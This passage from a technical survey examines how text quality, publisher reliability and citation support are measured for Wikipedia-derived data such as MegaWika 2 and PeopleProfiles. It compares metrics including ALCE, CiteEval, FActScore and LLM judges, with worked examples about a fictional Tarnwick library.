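|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Spearman | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Kendall | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Spearman and Kendall correlations depend only on the order of the labels, so confusing a 4 with a 5 can lower these correlations considerably, while Pearson gives more weight to the distance between a 1 and a 5. Most likely, GPT-4o reliably separates junk from real text but often disagrees with people about neighbouring classes. Barham and colleagues kept five classes anyway because prospective users preferred the finer scale.

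Finally, they trained a much smaller multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, on 60 percent of GPT-4o's labels, tested it on another 20 percent, and used it to label the whole corpus. In the table below, precision for a label is the share of texts with that label from the small model that also had it from GPT-4o. Recall is the share of texts with that label from GPT-4o that also got it from the small model, and F1 combines the two.

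| Label | What the text looks like | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | an error message, paywall notice, menu or advertisement | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 2 | probably not the source, such as unrelated excerpts or a mangled table | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | possibly the source, but often a book abstract or an "about" page | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 4 | the source, with formatting problems or irrelevant text mixed in | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
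| 5 | the source, clean and readable | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 4 or 5 | | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Most users will want to keep classes 4 and 5 and drop the rest, and the model does this well. It is poor at recognising class 2, where about half of its labels differ from GPT-4o's. The score for class 3 comes from only 14 languages because the other 36 had fewer than five test examples each.

The F1 score of 0.97 is a little less impressive than it looks, because a high F1 is easier to reach for common classes. If 70 percent of the test texts were in class 4 or 5, a program that put every text in that group would score 0.82. The scores are also averaged over languages, so Xhosa can count as much as English, even though English supplies about a third of the extracted texts.

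The small model's scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. If GPT-4o wrongly rates a certain kind of page as a good source, the small model scores higher for repeating the error. The only comparison with human labels covers 200 texts, and it tests GPT-4o rather than the small model, which labelled the corpus. Barham and colleagues could also have tested the small model on those texts, but they don't report doing so.

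A high label also doesn't show that the page is the source the Wikipedia editor meant to cite, because GPT-4o judged whether a text was the "intended source material" without seeing the Wikipedia sentence that cites it. If a local history site's domain expires and its new owner publishes well-written articles about gardening there, the extracted text may easily get a 5.

### Clean text and trustworthy publishers

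The text quality label rates the extracted text, not the publisher. Suppose a careful regional newspaper and a conspiracy site both write about the library in Tarnwick. The newspaper is behind a paywall, so the scraper gets only a subscription prompt, and the text gets a 1. The conspiracy site claims that the council burned the library down to destroy evidence, but its page is open and tidy, so its text gets a 5. Both labels are correct, because a checker can compare a Wikipedia sentence with the conspiracy site's text but not with a subscription prompt. A user who keeps only class 5 in the hope of training a model on trustworthy sources would therefore remove the newspaper and keep the conspiracy site.

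GPT-4o's input included the web address, so a site's reputation may have affected some of GPT-4o's labels. However, the class descriptions don't list reputation as a criterion, and the small model predicts the label from the text alone.

*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2026) uses "quality" in yet another sense. It ranks the text of the non-English Wikipedias on four levels, after finding text in the wrong language or script, repeated placeholder articles and many pages written by bots. This ranking doesn't rate the publishers that the articles cite either.

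### Ratings of publishers

To filter citations by publisher reliability, a user of MegaWika 2 has to match each citation's web domain with outside ratings. One source of ratings is the English Wikipedia's "perennial sources" list. According to *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023), the list covers only sources that editors have repeatedly discussed. It rates each as generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted.

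The list is therefore a record of disputes, and it leaves many sources unrated. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) counted 880 domains on the list and applied it to the English Wikipedia articles that have a counterpart in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia launched by Elon Musk. Generally reliable sources received 12.7 percent of the Wikipedia citations, generally unreliable ones 2.9 percent and blacklisted ones 0.04 percent. About 84 percent of the citations therefore had none of these three ratings. Ratings are much scarcer in other languages. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023) found such lists in 12 editions, while MegaWika 2 covers 50 languages. Only six of the lists were actively maintained, and of those, the Persian list had 14 web sources and the French one had no explicit ratings.

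D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, tried to fill the gaps by predicting a domain's rating from how editors treat it. Their model uses 52 features, such as how long links to the domain stay in articles and whether registered editors remove them. It reached an average F1 of about 0.80 in the largest language editions and 0.65 in mid-sized ones, with very uneven results in small ones. These scores measure agreement with the English list. The model did worse when it used only edits from before the list was introduced in 2018, so some of its success may come from editors enforcing the ratings it is supposed to predict.

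Commercial ratings cover more publishers, mainly in news. NewsGuard's journalists rate more than 10,000 domains on nine criteria and treat those scoring below 60 out of 100 as untrustworthy, according to *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025). *Friends as Sensors* (2026) notes that NewsGuard's scores don't measure the accuracy of individual articles. The website Media Bias/Fact Check rates over 9,200 outlets. In its factual rating, failed fact checks count for 40 percent, sourcing and transparency for 25 percent each, and one-sidedness for 10 percent, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026). D'Ignazi and colleagues found that its ratings align only weakly with Wikipedia's list, where Media Bias/Fact Check is itself rated "generally unreliable".

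Even so, professional raters mostly agree about which news sites are better than others. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86. They combined the sets into a single score from 0 to 1 for each of 11,520 domains, estimating missing ratings statistically. Raters can agree on the order of sites and still differ on which ones count as low quality. With a cut-off of 0.60, one set puts 80 percent of its sites in the low-quality group and another only 29 percent, partly because they rate different sites. If all the raters share a bias, the combined score will have it too.

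Ratings of this kind seem good enough to compare large collections. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cites a smaller share of reliable sources than Wikipedia does, judged by Wikipedia's own list. That list may favour Wikipedia, but the combined scores from Lin and colleagues give a similar result, with domains scoring at least 0.6 receiving 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's.

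Automatic ratings could cover far more of the web, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) assembled 662,575 domains labelled as credible or not and trained models on the text of each site and the links between sites. The best model was right 85 percent of the time, against 53 percent for giving every site the same answer. But nearly all of the labels come from datasets for detecting phishing, which is fraud by fake websites, so this result is weak evidence that the model can tell a careful newspaper from a careless one. A version trained only on the misinformation labels got 47 percent on the full test set, which suggests that detecting misinformation and detecting phishing have little in common. On the more relevant test, predicting Lin and colleagues' combined scores for news sites, the best model was off by 0.107 on average, compared with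 0.167 for always guessing the mean.

Kondrup and colleagues also gave a language model, GPT-5-mini, only the domain name, and it did no better than giving the same answer every time. The results in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) look much more encouraging, with three models agreeing on 85 to 97 percent of the news outlets that NewsGuard, a professional rating service, had already rated unreliable. But the models had probably read about many of those outlets in training. They can't have read much about an obscure phishing site, and the same is likely true of the local history page that a Wikipedia article cites.

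All of these methods give one rating to a whole domain, which can be wrong for a particular page. Lin and colleagues point out that low-quality sites often reprint articles from agencies such as the Associated Press. ResearchGate, where academics upload their papers, is rated "generally unreliable" on Wikipedia's list because anyone can publish there without review. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that editors nonetheless treat it like a reliable source, perhaps because it offers free copies of peer-reviewed papers. Some of the most cited domains, such as archive.org and Google Books, mainly host other publishers' work. A rating for archive.org doesn't apply to the newspaper whose page it has saved, so a user has to extract the original address from the archive link and look that up.

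## How is the support for a single claim scored?

To score how well a report's citations support it, a checker usually splits the text into claims, restores any context the claims have lost, fetches the cited sources, judges whether they support each claim, and combines the verdicts. Research groups that make different choices at these steps can give the same report very different scores.

### Citation recall and precision

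*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two measures that most later work uses or adapts. The measures are part of ALCE, a benchmark in which a language model answers questions from a fixed collection of 100-word passages and cites up to three passages per sentence. Earlier studies had mostly paid people to rate citations, which is expensive and hard to repeat.

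Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources, taken together, support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. To make "contribute" exact, write φ(*X*, *s*) = 1 if the text *X* supports the claim *s*, and 0 if it doesn't, and let *C* be all the sources that *s* cites. Then:

- The claim *s* scores 1 for recall if it has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1.
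- A citation *c* is *irrelevant* if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, it doesn't support the claim alone, and the other sources support the claim without it.
- The citation *c* scores 1 for precision if *s* scores 1 for recall and *c* isn't irrelevant.

A report's recall is the average over its claims, and its precision is the average over its citations. Take a report with four claims:

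| Claim | Cites | What the sources do | Recall of the claim | Citations that earn credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A supports it | 1 | A |
| 2 | A, B | only A supports it | 1 | A |
| 3 | B, C | B and C support it only together | 1 | B and C |
| 4 | D | D doesn't support it | 0 | none |

Recall is 3/4 and precision is 4/6. Source B earns nothing in claim 2, where A is enough without it, but it earns credit in claim 3, where C isn't. Claim 4 shows why precision also requires the claim to have full support. Removing D leaves claim 4 with no sources, and no sources can't support it, so D doesn't meet the definition of irrelevant. Without the extra requirement, a citation to a useless page would earn credit. (Under the stricter measure called sentence support, every citation must support the sentence by itself, and only claim 1 would pass.)

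Gao and colleagues didn't want to penalize redundant sources, since people often cite several for an important point. But their definition avoids this penalty only when each source supports the whole claim. Suppose a sentence says that the Tarnwick library opened in 1931 and burned down in 1968, and cites a local history for the opening and two newspapers for the fire. Neither newspaper supports the whole sentence, and the sentence is still supported if either one is removed. Both therefore count as irrelevant, and precision is 1/3, although removing both would leave the fire without a source. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their human raters gave credit to any citation that at least partly supported a fully supported sentence, so all three citations would have received credit. The automatic version couldn't do this because no model at the time could reliably detect partial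 support.

A system can also score well on both recall and precision with a poor answer. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that passage, both scores reached 98.7 percent. But these answers contained only 18.9 percent of the facts a good answer needed, compared with 40.4 percent for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore scores correctness separately.

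### Splitting the text into claims

ALCE treats each sentence as one claim. If a sentence says that the library opened in 1931, burned down in 1968 and reopened in 1972, and the cited page confirms everything except the reopening, the sentence scores 0. Scoring its three subclaims separately would give it 2/3, as would splitting it into three sentences. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, object that sentence scoring penalizes sentences with several facts too heavily and rewards unnatural text made of short sentences.

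In *Wyvern*, a system that writes illustrated technical reports, Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026) use ALCE's recall and precision but compute them over subclaims to avoid cases of partial support. Splitting claims reduces these cases, but *WiCE* showed that it doesn't eliminate them.

Splitting a claim should in theory raise scores, but it can also lower them, because automatic judges tend to pass a long claim when the source supports most of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its system repeatedly made this error when it left a complex statement whole. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a model can mark a three-part claim as supported because evidence for two parts outweighs a contradiction of the third.

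It's less clear that splitting makes the verdicts more accurate overall. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the effect varies with the length of the text and the strength of the checker. A plausible reason, from *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), is that the benefit depends on each subclaim having its own evidence. On one dataset, splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 with such evidence, but made almost no difference when every subclaim got the evidence for the whole claim. On another, where the subclaims had no evidence of their own, splitting lowered F1 by about 0.07.

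Citation checkers often don't know which of a sentence's sources is meant to support which subclaim. Martin and colleagues, for example, assign every source that a sentence cites to every subclaim in it. The character offsets in MegaWika 2 could help match sources to subclaims.

### Restoring context and choosing what to score

A claim taken out of its paragraph may no longer make sense. ALCE gives its judge each sentence without the rest of the answer, and *CiteEval* gives the example "It establishes the concept of inertia", where the judge can't know what "It" refers to. Martin and colleagues have a language model rewrite each subclaim so that it stands alone. *CiteEval* instead shows the judge all the statements in the answer. Rewriting makes the later steps simpler, but if the model misreads a pronoun, the checker will test a claim that the answer didn't make.

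Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested fact-checking models on examples from 14 datasets and dropped unclear claims such as "This is not considered overpopulation". This filter removed about 42 percent of the examples. Dropping unclear claims is reasonable for comparing checkers, but it would be a mistake for scoring a report, because a system that writes vaguely would have its vaguest claims excluded from its score.

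Some sentences need no citation. Gao and colleagues assumed that almost every sentence does, so in ALCE an uncited "Therefore, an Oreo without the filling has 21.6 calories" scores 0, even if the calculation follows from the previous sentence. Annotators for *CiteEval* found that 87 percent of statements drew on the retrieved documents. Another 9.3 percent followed from earlier statements in the answer, 3.1 percent came from the model's own knowledge, and 0.6 percent repeated the user's question.

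Suppose a report has ten sentences, of which six have good citations, two have bad ones and two need none. Recall is 6/10 if the two that need no citation count as failures, 8/10 if they count as successes, and 6/8 if the checker leaves them out. All three conventions are in use. According to *CiteEval*, the metric published with the LongCite models gives full marks to sentences that need no citation, which inflates the scores of long answers.

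A checker may also ignore every uncited sentence, on the grounds that users mostly check the cited ones. *CiteEval* reports scores both ways. LongCite-8B scores 0.85 when only cited sentences count and 0.56 when missing citations count against it. GPT-4o scores higher than Llama-3-70b on cited sentences (0.949 to 0.926) but lower when missing citations count (0.898 to 0.909).

### Fetching the cited text

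ALCE's passages come from a fixed collection, so the checker always has them. With live web pages, someone has to decide how to score a citation when the page won't open. If source D in the worked example is a dead link and the checker counts it as a failure, recall stays at 3/4 and precision at 4/6. If the checker drops claim 4 instead, recall rises to 3/3 and precision to 4/5.

A judge may also be unable to read several long sources at once. Martin and colleagues, for example, consider it infeasible to join the sources when they are long videos. But a checker that reads sources one at a time will judge claim 3 unsupported, because the claim needs B and C together. Recall then falls to 2/4 and precision to 2/6.

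When Wyvern checks its own drafts, it first compares each claim with summaries of the cited sources and reads the full text only if the summaries don't seem to support the claim. This saves computation, but it means the full text can only change a verdict from unsupported to supported. If a summary overstates a finding and the report repeats the overstatement, the checker will pass the claim without reading the full text.

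### Entailment models

ALCE scores support with TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues compared its results with those of paid raters on answers from three systems. For recall, the model and the raters agreed on 85.1 percent of judgments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.698. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For precision, they agreed on 77.6 percent, with a kappa of 0.525. People considered useful about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant. These disagreements arose mostly because the model can't detect partial support.

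Errors in scoring individual claims can partly cancel out in an average. On one set of questions, ALCE's automatic scoring gave ChatGPT's answers a recall of 75.3 percent, and people gave them 74.7 percent. The scores differed more when Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. ALCE then gave 83.9 percent and people gave 79.3 percent. The answers had improved, but about half of the apparent gain came from selecting answers that the scoring model had overrated.

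In 2024, Li, Yue and colleagues combined human-labelled examples from several datasets into AttributionBench. Their fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached only about 80 percent on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, ran eight older and newer automatic scorers on 1,610 AttributionBench examples. The table gives the AUROC for five of them, the chance that a scorer ranks a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. Guessing would score 0.50.

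| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | Stanford-GenSearch (AI search engines) | LFQA (long answers) | ExpertQA (experts' questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model trained on general text | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Entailment model trained on fact-checking | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| MiniCheck, built to check claims against documents | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| BERTScore, a measure of similar wording | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
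| Share of words in common | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The general entailment model is the best on short claims, but on long answers it is close to guessing, and counting shared words does much better. This is most likely because many of the unsupported sentences in LFQA cite passages about something else, which counting shared words can detect. The method can't distinguish "opened in 1931" from "opened in 1913", however, and it scores only 0.62 on VitaminC, a dataset of short claims with small edits, compared with 0.81 for the general entailment model.

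The entailment model was the best scorer on HAGRID, another set of long answers, which has short quotations as evidence, so long answers alone don't explain its failure. Long evidence may be the cause, but doubling the amount of text the model could read didn't help. When Ding and colleagues chose the scorer with the best average on three of the datasets and used it on the fourth, its AUROC there was on average 0.17 below that of the best scorer. A score from a dataset of short questions is therefore little help in choosing a checker for long reports.

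### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general language model with written instructions for deciding whether a source supports a claim. Ding and colleagues tested one recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a sample from the same four datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. It cost about a hundred times as much as the automatic scorers, and 15 percent of its outputs contained no usable score.

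The advantage seems largest when a claim requires several steps of reasoning. Seo and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 nine worked examples in its instructions, and it reached a macro-F1 of 88.7 on their cleaned-up data, compared with 81.2 for MiniCheck. On ordinary claims from summaries and answers, o1 scored 85.4 and MiniCheck 82.0, but on the hardest dataset, which includes financial tables, they scored 75.1 and 59.3. Worked examples helped almost every language model the researchers tried, perhaps because it's hard to describe every borderline case in an instruction.

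*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and cited pages. The pairs came from one long report on 25 topics, with planted errors in about 60 percent of its claims. In one planted error, the report calls a Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The judges caught most of the errors, including about 86 percent of the subtlest kinds. They were worse at accepting good citations. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18 percent of the claims that the cited page supported, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, rejected 47 percent.

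The two models have almost the same F1, 0.67 and 0.65, but they would lead to very different estimates of how much of the report is supported. The true share of supported pairs was 18.4 percent. The published error rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini would mark about 26 percent of pairs as supported, and GPT-OSS-120B about 12 percent.

In general, if the true share of supported claims is *p*, and a judge misses a share *m* of these and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the others, it will report

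measured share = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

For GPT-OSS-120B, *m* is 0.47 and *f* is about 0.02. If these rates held for a much better report, in which 80 percent of claims were supported, the judge would mark only 43 percent as supported. A user who has measured *m* and *f* on similar text can correct the score by solving the equation for *p*, but measuring these rates requires labels from people.

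Those labels also need care, because two of the judges under test, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, helped produce them. They were among six LLMs that proposed labels for Leung and colleagues, and a human reviewer checked every label and settled the cases where the six disagreed. GPT-5-mini came top in judging relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 in judging support, but the overlap makes these results hard to interpret. Leung and colleagues argue that it doesn't affect their main conclusion, that expensive judges aren't reliably better than cheap ones. On the disputed cases, GPT-5.4-mini replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the top judge of support.

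LLM judges can also be too lenient. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared an LLM judge's decisions with those of researchers. The two agreed on whether the sources fully supported a claim in 69 percent of cases, and on individual citations in 75 percent. In 85 percent of the disagreements about claims, the LLM rated the claim as fully supported and the researchers didn't. The researchers were told to accept a claim only if the sources supported every aspect of it. Leaving out one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75 percent for claims and 81 percent for citations, so unclear writing caused some of the disagreement.

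A human verdict on support isn't always better than a model's. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on answers from 45 systems and found that they disagreed mainly about partial support. Another person, who judged a sample of the disagreements without knowing the earlier verdicts, agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original judges. Some of the original judges had apparently not read the passages carefully.

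### Agreement among judges

Using several LLM judges may cost less than collecting human labels, but the judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people. Ding and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other on 160 examples, with a kappa of 0.83, but much less with people, at about 0.47. The models' accuracy against the human labels was around 90 percent on short factual claims and around 60 percent on ExpertQA. The two models may share the same errors, or a standard that differs from the annotators', so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

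Voting mainly makes the standard for the label "supported" stricter. *A²Search* (2025) used four LLMs to check more than 200,000 candidate answers against evidence from a search. The share they marked as supported ranged from 8.5 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Judges who must say "supported" | Answers that pass | Agreement with people on those answers |
|---|---|---|
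| at least 1 of 4 | 27.3% | 64% |
| at least 2 | 17.3% | 79% |
| at least 3 | 9.4% | 96% |
| all 4 | 4.6% | 99% |

A unanimous vote is almost always right, but it discards most of the good answers. If people would confirm 64 percent of the answers in the top row, the unanimous vote keeps only about a quarter of those. This is fine for collecting clean training data, but 4.6 percent would be far too low as an estimate of how many answers have support. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues more generally that averaging judges or taking a majority vote can't replace comparison with known correct labels, because each judge has its own threshold and combining them still provides no fixed reference point.

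### Ambiguous labels

Human-labelled datasets contain errors and ambiguous cases. Seo and colleagues judged 6.7 percent of the 1,749 examples they had left after filtering to be mislabelled and 9.1 percent to be ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the statement has "Red Devils" where the source has only "United". A football fan would know that both names mean Manchester United, but that fact isn't in the source. In others, the source has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000.

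After the mislabelled examples were corrected and the ambiguous ones removed, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, overtaken by o1 and two open reasoning models. Differences of a few points between checkers, which papers often present as progress, can therefore depend on the labels.

The new ranking may slightly favour LLMs. To save time, Seo and colleagues inspected only examples where at least one of four LLMs disagreed with the original label and gave reasoning that other LLM judges accepted. Corrections could therefore only move labels toward an LLM's verdict, and errors that all four shared with the annotators stayed in the data. The ranking excludes those four models, but other LLMs probably make many of the same judgments.

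The same selection probably explains why o1 got a macro-F1 of 9.4 on the ambiguous examples, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 13.5. Both scores are far below what guessing would achieve, which is expected because the examples were picked for LLMs' disagreement with the label. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets follow different conventions for borderline cases. They also warn against applying their combined figure of 16 percent to the original datasets, since they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples.

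### Combining the verdicts

A checker that splits a sentence into subclaims must then combine their verdicts. *CREDENCE* describes two rules for this in different places. One gives the whole claim the most common verdict among its subclaims. The other, stricter rule marks the claim as contradicted if any subclaim is contradicted, and as uncertain if any is uncertain. If a source supports two facts in a sentence and contradicts a third, the sentence passes under the first rule and fails under the second. Only the stricter rule fits the "according to" test, which requires full support.

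The stricter rule also compounds the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects one supported subclaim in ten, and its errors are independent, it will reject 27 percent of fully supported sentences with three facts. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports that fact-checking systems performed slightly worse when every part of a claim had to pass, and suggests this was because some parts were minor details that are hard to verify.

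A combined score for several reports can be either the average of their individual scores or the share of all their claims that are supported. Suppose one report has two claims, both supported, and another has twenty, of which ten are supported. The average is 75 percent, but the share is 12 out of 22, or 55 percent.

### The objection to yes-or-no entailment

*CiteEval* argues that entailment is the wrong test of a citation's quality, even when it is judged perfectly. In its main example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script that explains inertia correctly. The script supports the sentence, so recall is 1, even though the system had also retrieved a better source. A citation that supports half of a sentence scores 0, even if it would be useful to a reader and no better source was available.

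*CiteEval* compares the cited sources with everything the system retrieved. Annotators first decide whether a statement needs a citation, then mark which citations they would add or delete, and rate the result from 1 to 5. In an automatic version, GPT-4o goes through similar steps. For single statements, this version's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.41 for ALCE-style recall using an older entailment model, and 0.61 for a recall measure that used GPT-4o and allowed partial support.

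About 0.2 of the improvement over ALCE thus came with the measure that used GPT-4o, before any of *CiteEval*'s own steps were added. The comparison also favours *CiteEval*, since the raters followed its guidelines and the older measures were not designed to predict a preference for physics books over film scripts. The objection is still a good one, because a person choosing between AI systems would want the one that cites the physics book.

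The narrower test still has advantages for checking whether a reader can verify a sentence. *CiteEval*'s full method needs every document the system retrieved, but commercial search engines usually show only the ones they cite. Wikipedia has no comparable list of documents, because nobody records which sources an editor read but did not cite.

### Checking against a reference corpus

FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, also splits a text into single facts, but it doesn't look at citations. It reports the share of facts that a chosen reference source, such as Wikipedia, supports. Consider again the claim that the Tarnwick library opened in 1931:

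| Cited page | Reference corpus | Citation recall | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives 1931, a misprint | gives 1913 | 1 | 0 |
| is about the town's bridges | gives 1931 | 0 | 1 |
| gives 1931 | doesn't mention the library | 1 | 0 |

FActScore is closer to a measure of factual accuracy, provided that the reference is correct and covers the topic. Its successors mostly change which claims are checked and where the evidence comes from. VeriScore keeps only claims that a model classifies as verifiable and uses Google to find evidence. *MedScore* (2025), which adapts the method to medical answers, found that the choice of verification method greatly changes the score. RAGAS, another widely used tool, compares claims with all the documents a system retrieved, so a claim can pass because one document supports it even if its citation points to another.

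Martin and colleagues report separate scores for facts and for citations, which avoids confusing the two. They note that a human-written reference is never complete, so a true statement that it leaves out counts as an error. A low FActScore for a town as obscure as Tarnwick might only reflect gaps in the reference. A reference corpus made from Wikipedia also can't be used to check Wikipedia, since every article would support itself.

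## How often do Wikipedia's own citations support its claims?

*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) reports that in English Wikipedia's biographies, about 30 percent of the claims that cite a readable web page have no support on that page. Its dataset, PeopleProfiles, takes articles and scraped sources from MegaWika 2 and adds judgments of how far each source supports the claim that cites it. A language model made nearly all of these judgments. The 30 percent figure depends on the model's instructions, on which sources it could read and on how editors place their citations, so it is weak evidence of how much of Wikipedia is false.

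### How PeopleProfiles scores a claim

Walden and colleagues chose 1,485 people whose biographies had appeared in earlier fact-checking studies. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, split the sentences into single facts and rewrote each fact so it made sense on its own.

The opening section of a Wikipedia article summarizes the rest, and editors often leave citations out of it because the body has them. PeopleProfiles therefore compares about 49,000 claims from opening sections with the body of the same article, and about 98,500 claims from article bodies with the web pages they cite. It omits body sentences that have no citation and those that cite only books, paywalled articles or pages that the scraper couldn't read.

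For each claim, GPT-4o-mini read the article body or the source and picked up to three sentences with the strongest evidence for or against the claim. It then gave a score from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported). Its instructions include these examples:

| Claim | Evidence in the source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A promotional video was 60 minutes long | The video pleased everyone who wished *Friends* were an hour long | 1 |
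| Matthew Perry's funeral was at Forest Lawn Memorial Park (Hollywood Hills), a cemetery | The service was at Forest Lawn Memorial Park in Los Angeles | 0.9 |
| Margaret Rose Vendryes gave a lecture in 2015 | She will give a lecture "this Thursday, February 5" | 0.5 |
| Ottawa is in Ontario and is where Perry went to school | none | 0 |
| *Methane Momma* is a short film directed by Alain Rimbert | Van Peebles recorded a poem called "Methane Momma" | −0.7 |

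The last score is hard to defend, since a film can be based on a recorded poem.

The model may use only the sentences it picked from the source, not the rest of the source or common knowledge. If a claim mentions that London is in England, one of those sentences has to confirm it. This rule causes problems when the rewriting adds details to a claim. Suppose an article on the Tarnwick library has the sentence "It burned down in 1968", and the model rewrites this as "The Tarnwick library, designed by Edith Moss, burned down in 1968". The editor cited a newspaper report only for the fire, but the report now supports only part of the claim because it doesn't name the architect.

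To test the model, three of the authors scored 160 claims from ten biographies, with two people judging each claim. They tried many prompts on these claims and kept the one whose answers agreed best with the human ones. Agreement between the model and the people reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66 on the support scores and an F1 of 0.63 on the choice of evidence sentences. In a preprint of the paper, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) reported an alpha of 0.54 among the people alone, which rose to 0.65 when they added the model's scores. The model seems to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. But its agreement is probably lower on other claims, because the authors used the same 160 claims to choose the prompt and measure the agreement. Those claims also all came from article bodies, so they don't test the scores for opening sections.

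### How many claims have support

Researchers usually divide a dataset into parts for training, development and testing, and the main results for PeopleProfiles come from the development set:

| Result | Share | Part of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Opening claims without support in the article body | 21.7% | development set |
| Body claims without support in the cited page | 29.5% | development set |
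| Opening claims that can't be traced through the body to a source | 82% | not stated |

The development set has 9,272 opening claims and 19,712 body claims, but they come from only 256 articles. Claims in one article often share sources and editors, so the percentages are less precise than the number of claims suggests. The preprint gave lower figures for the same set, 19.3 percent for opening claims and 26.5 percent for body claims.

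About another third of the claims had partial support, so fewer than half had full support. The partly supported claims would fail under the AIS definition, which is too harsh for many of them. For example, a reader of the report on Matthew Perry's funeral would probably accept the claim that scored 0.9.

The 82 percent results mainly from where editors put their citations. To trace an opening claim to a source, Walden and colleagues found the body sentences that support it, then checked the sources cited in those sentences. Most of the sentences had no citation of their own. An opening claim counts as untraceable even if the citation comes one sentence after the supporting sentence.

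For the other opening claims, the preprint estimates how well the sources support the body sentences behind them. Suppose a body sentence contains three facts, with scores of 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.67 and the product is 0. On the development set, average support was 0.41 with means and 0.12 with products within each sentence. The product is probably too strict, since an opening claim may depend on only one of the sentence's facts.

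### Why an unsupported claim may be true

A claim counts as unsupported if its score is 0 or lower, and a score of 0 means the model found no evidence either way. Walden and colleagues expected few refuted claims, and most scores do lie close to 0 or 1. Nearly all unsupported claims are therefore ones the source doesn't address.

Many of the unsupported opening claims give a date or place of birth or death that appears nowhere in the body. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage this, but a birth date isn't suspect just because the body omits it. An opening claim with a good citation would also count as unsupported if the body didn't repeat it. Other claims, such as the origin of a nickname, are hard to attribute to a particular sentence.

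For body claims, a common problem is that the evidence is in a source the model couldn't read. Many biographies rely heavily on books and paywalled articles. If a sentence cites a web page for the Tarnwick library's opening and a book for the fire, the claim about the fire gets a 0 because the book isn't available. Walden and colleagues defend the restriction, arguing that most readers can't check such sources either. The restriction is reasonable for measuring how much of an article a reader can verify online, but it makes the 29.5 percent a poor measure of how carefully editors cite.

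Even when the source is available, a checker can overlook the evidence. Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, built SIDE, a system that looks for weak citations on Wikipedia and suggests replacements. They showed crowd workers one passage from each cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. They then looked more closely at some of the cases where the workers had found no evidence:

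| What the closer look found | Share |
|---|---|
| No evidence | 41.3% |
| Partial evidence | 18.2% |
| Full evidence in one passage | 16.7% |
| Full evidence spread over several passages | 13.5% |
| Evidence outside the scraped text, for example in a video | 7.1% |
| Page behind a paywall | 3.2% |

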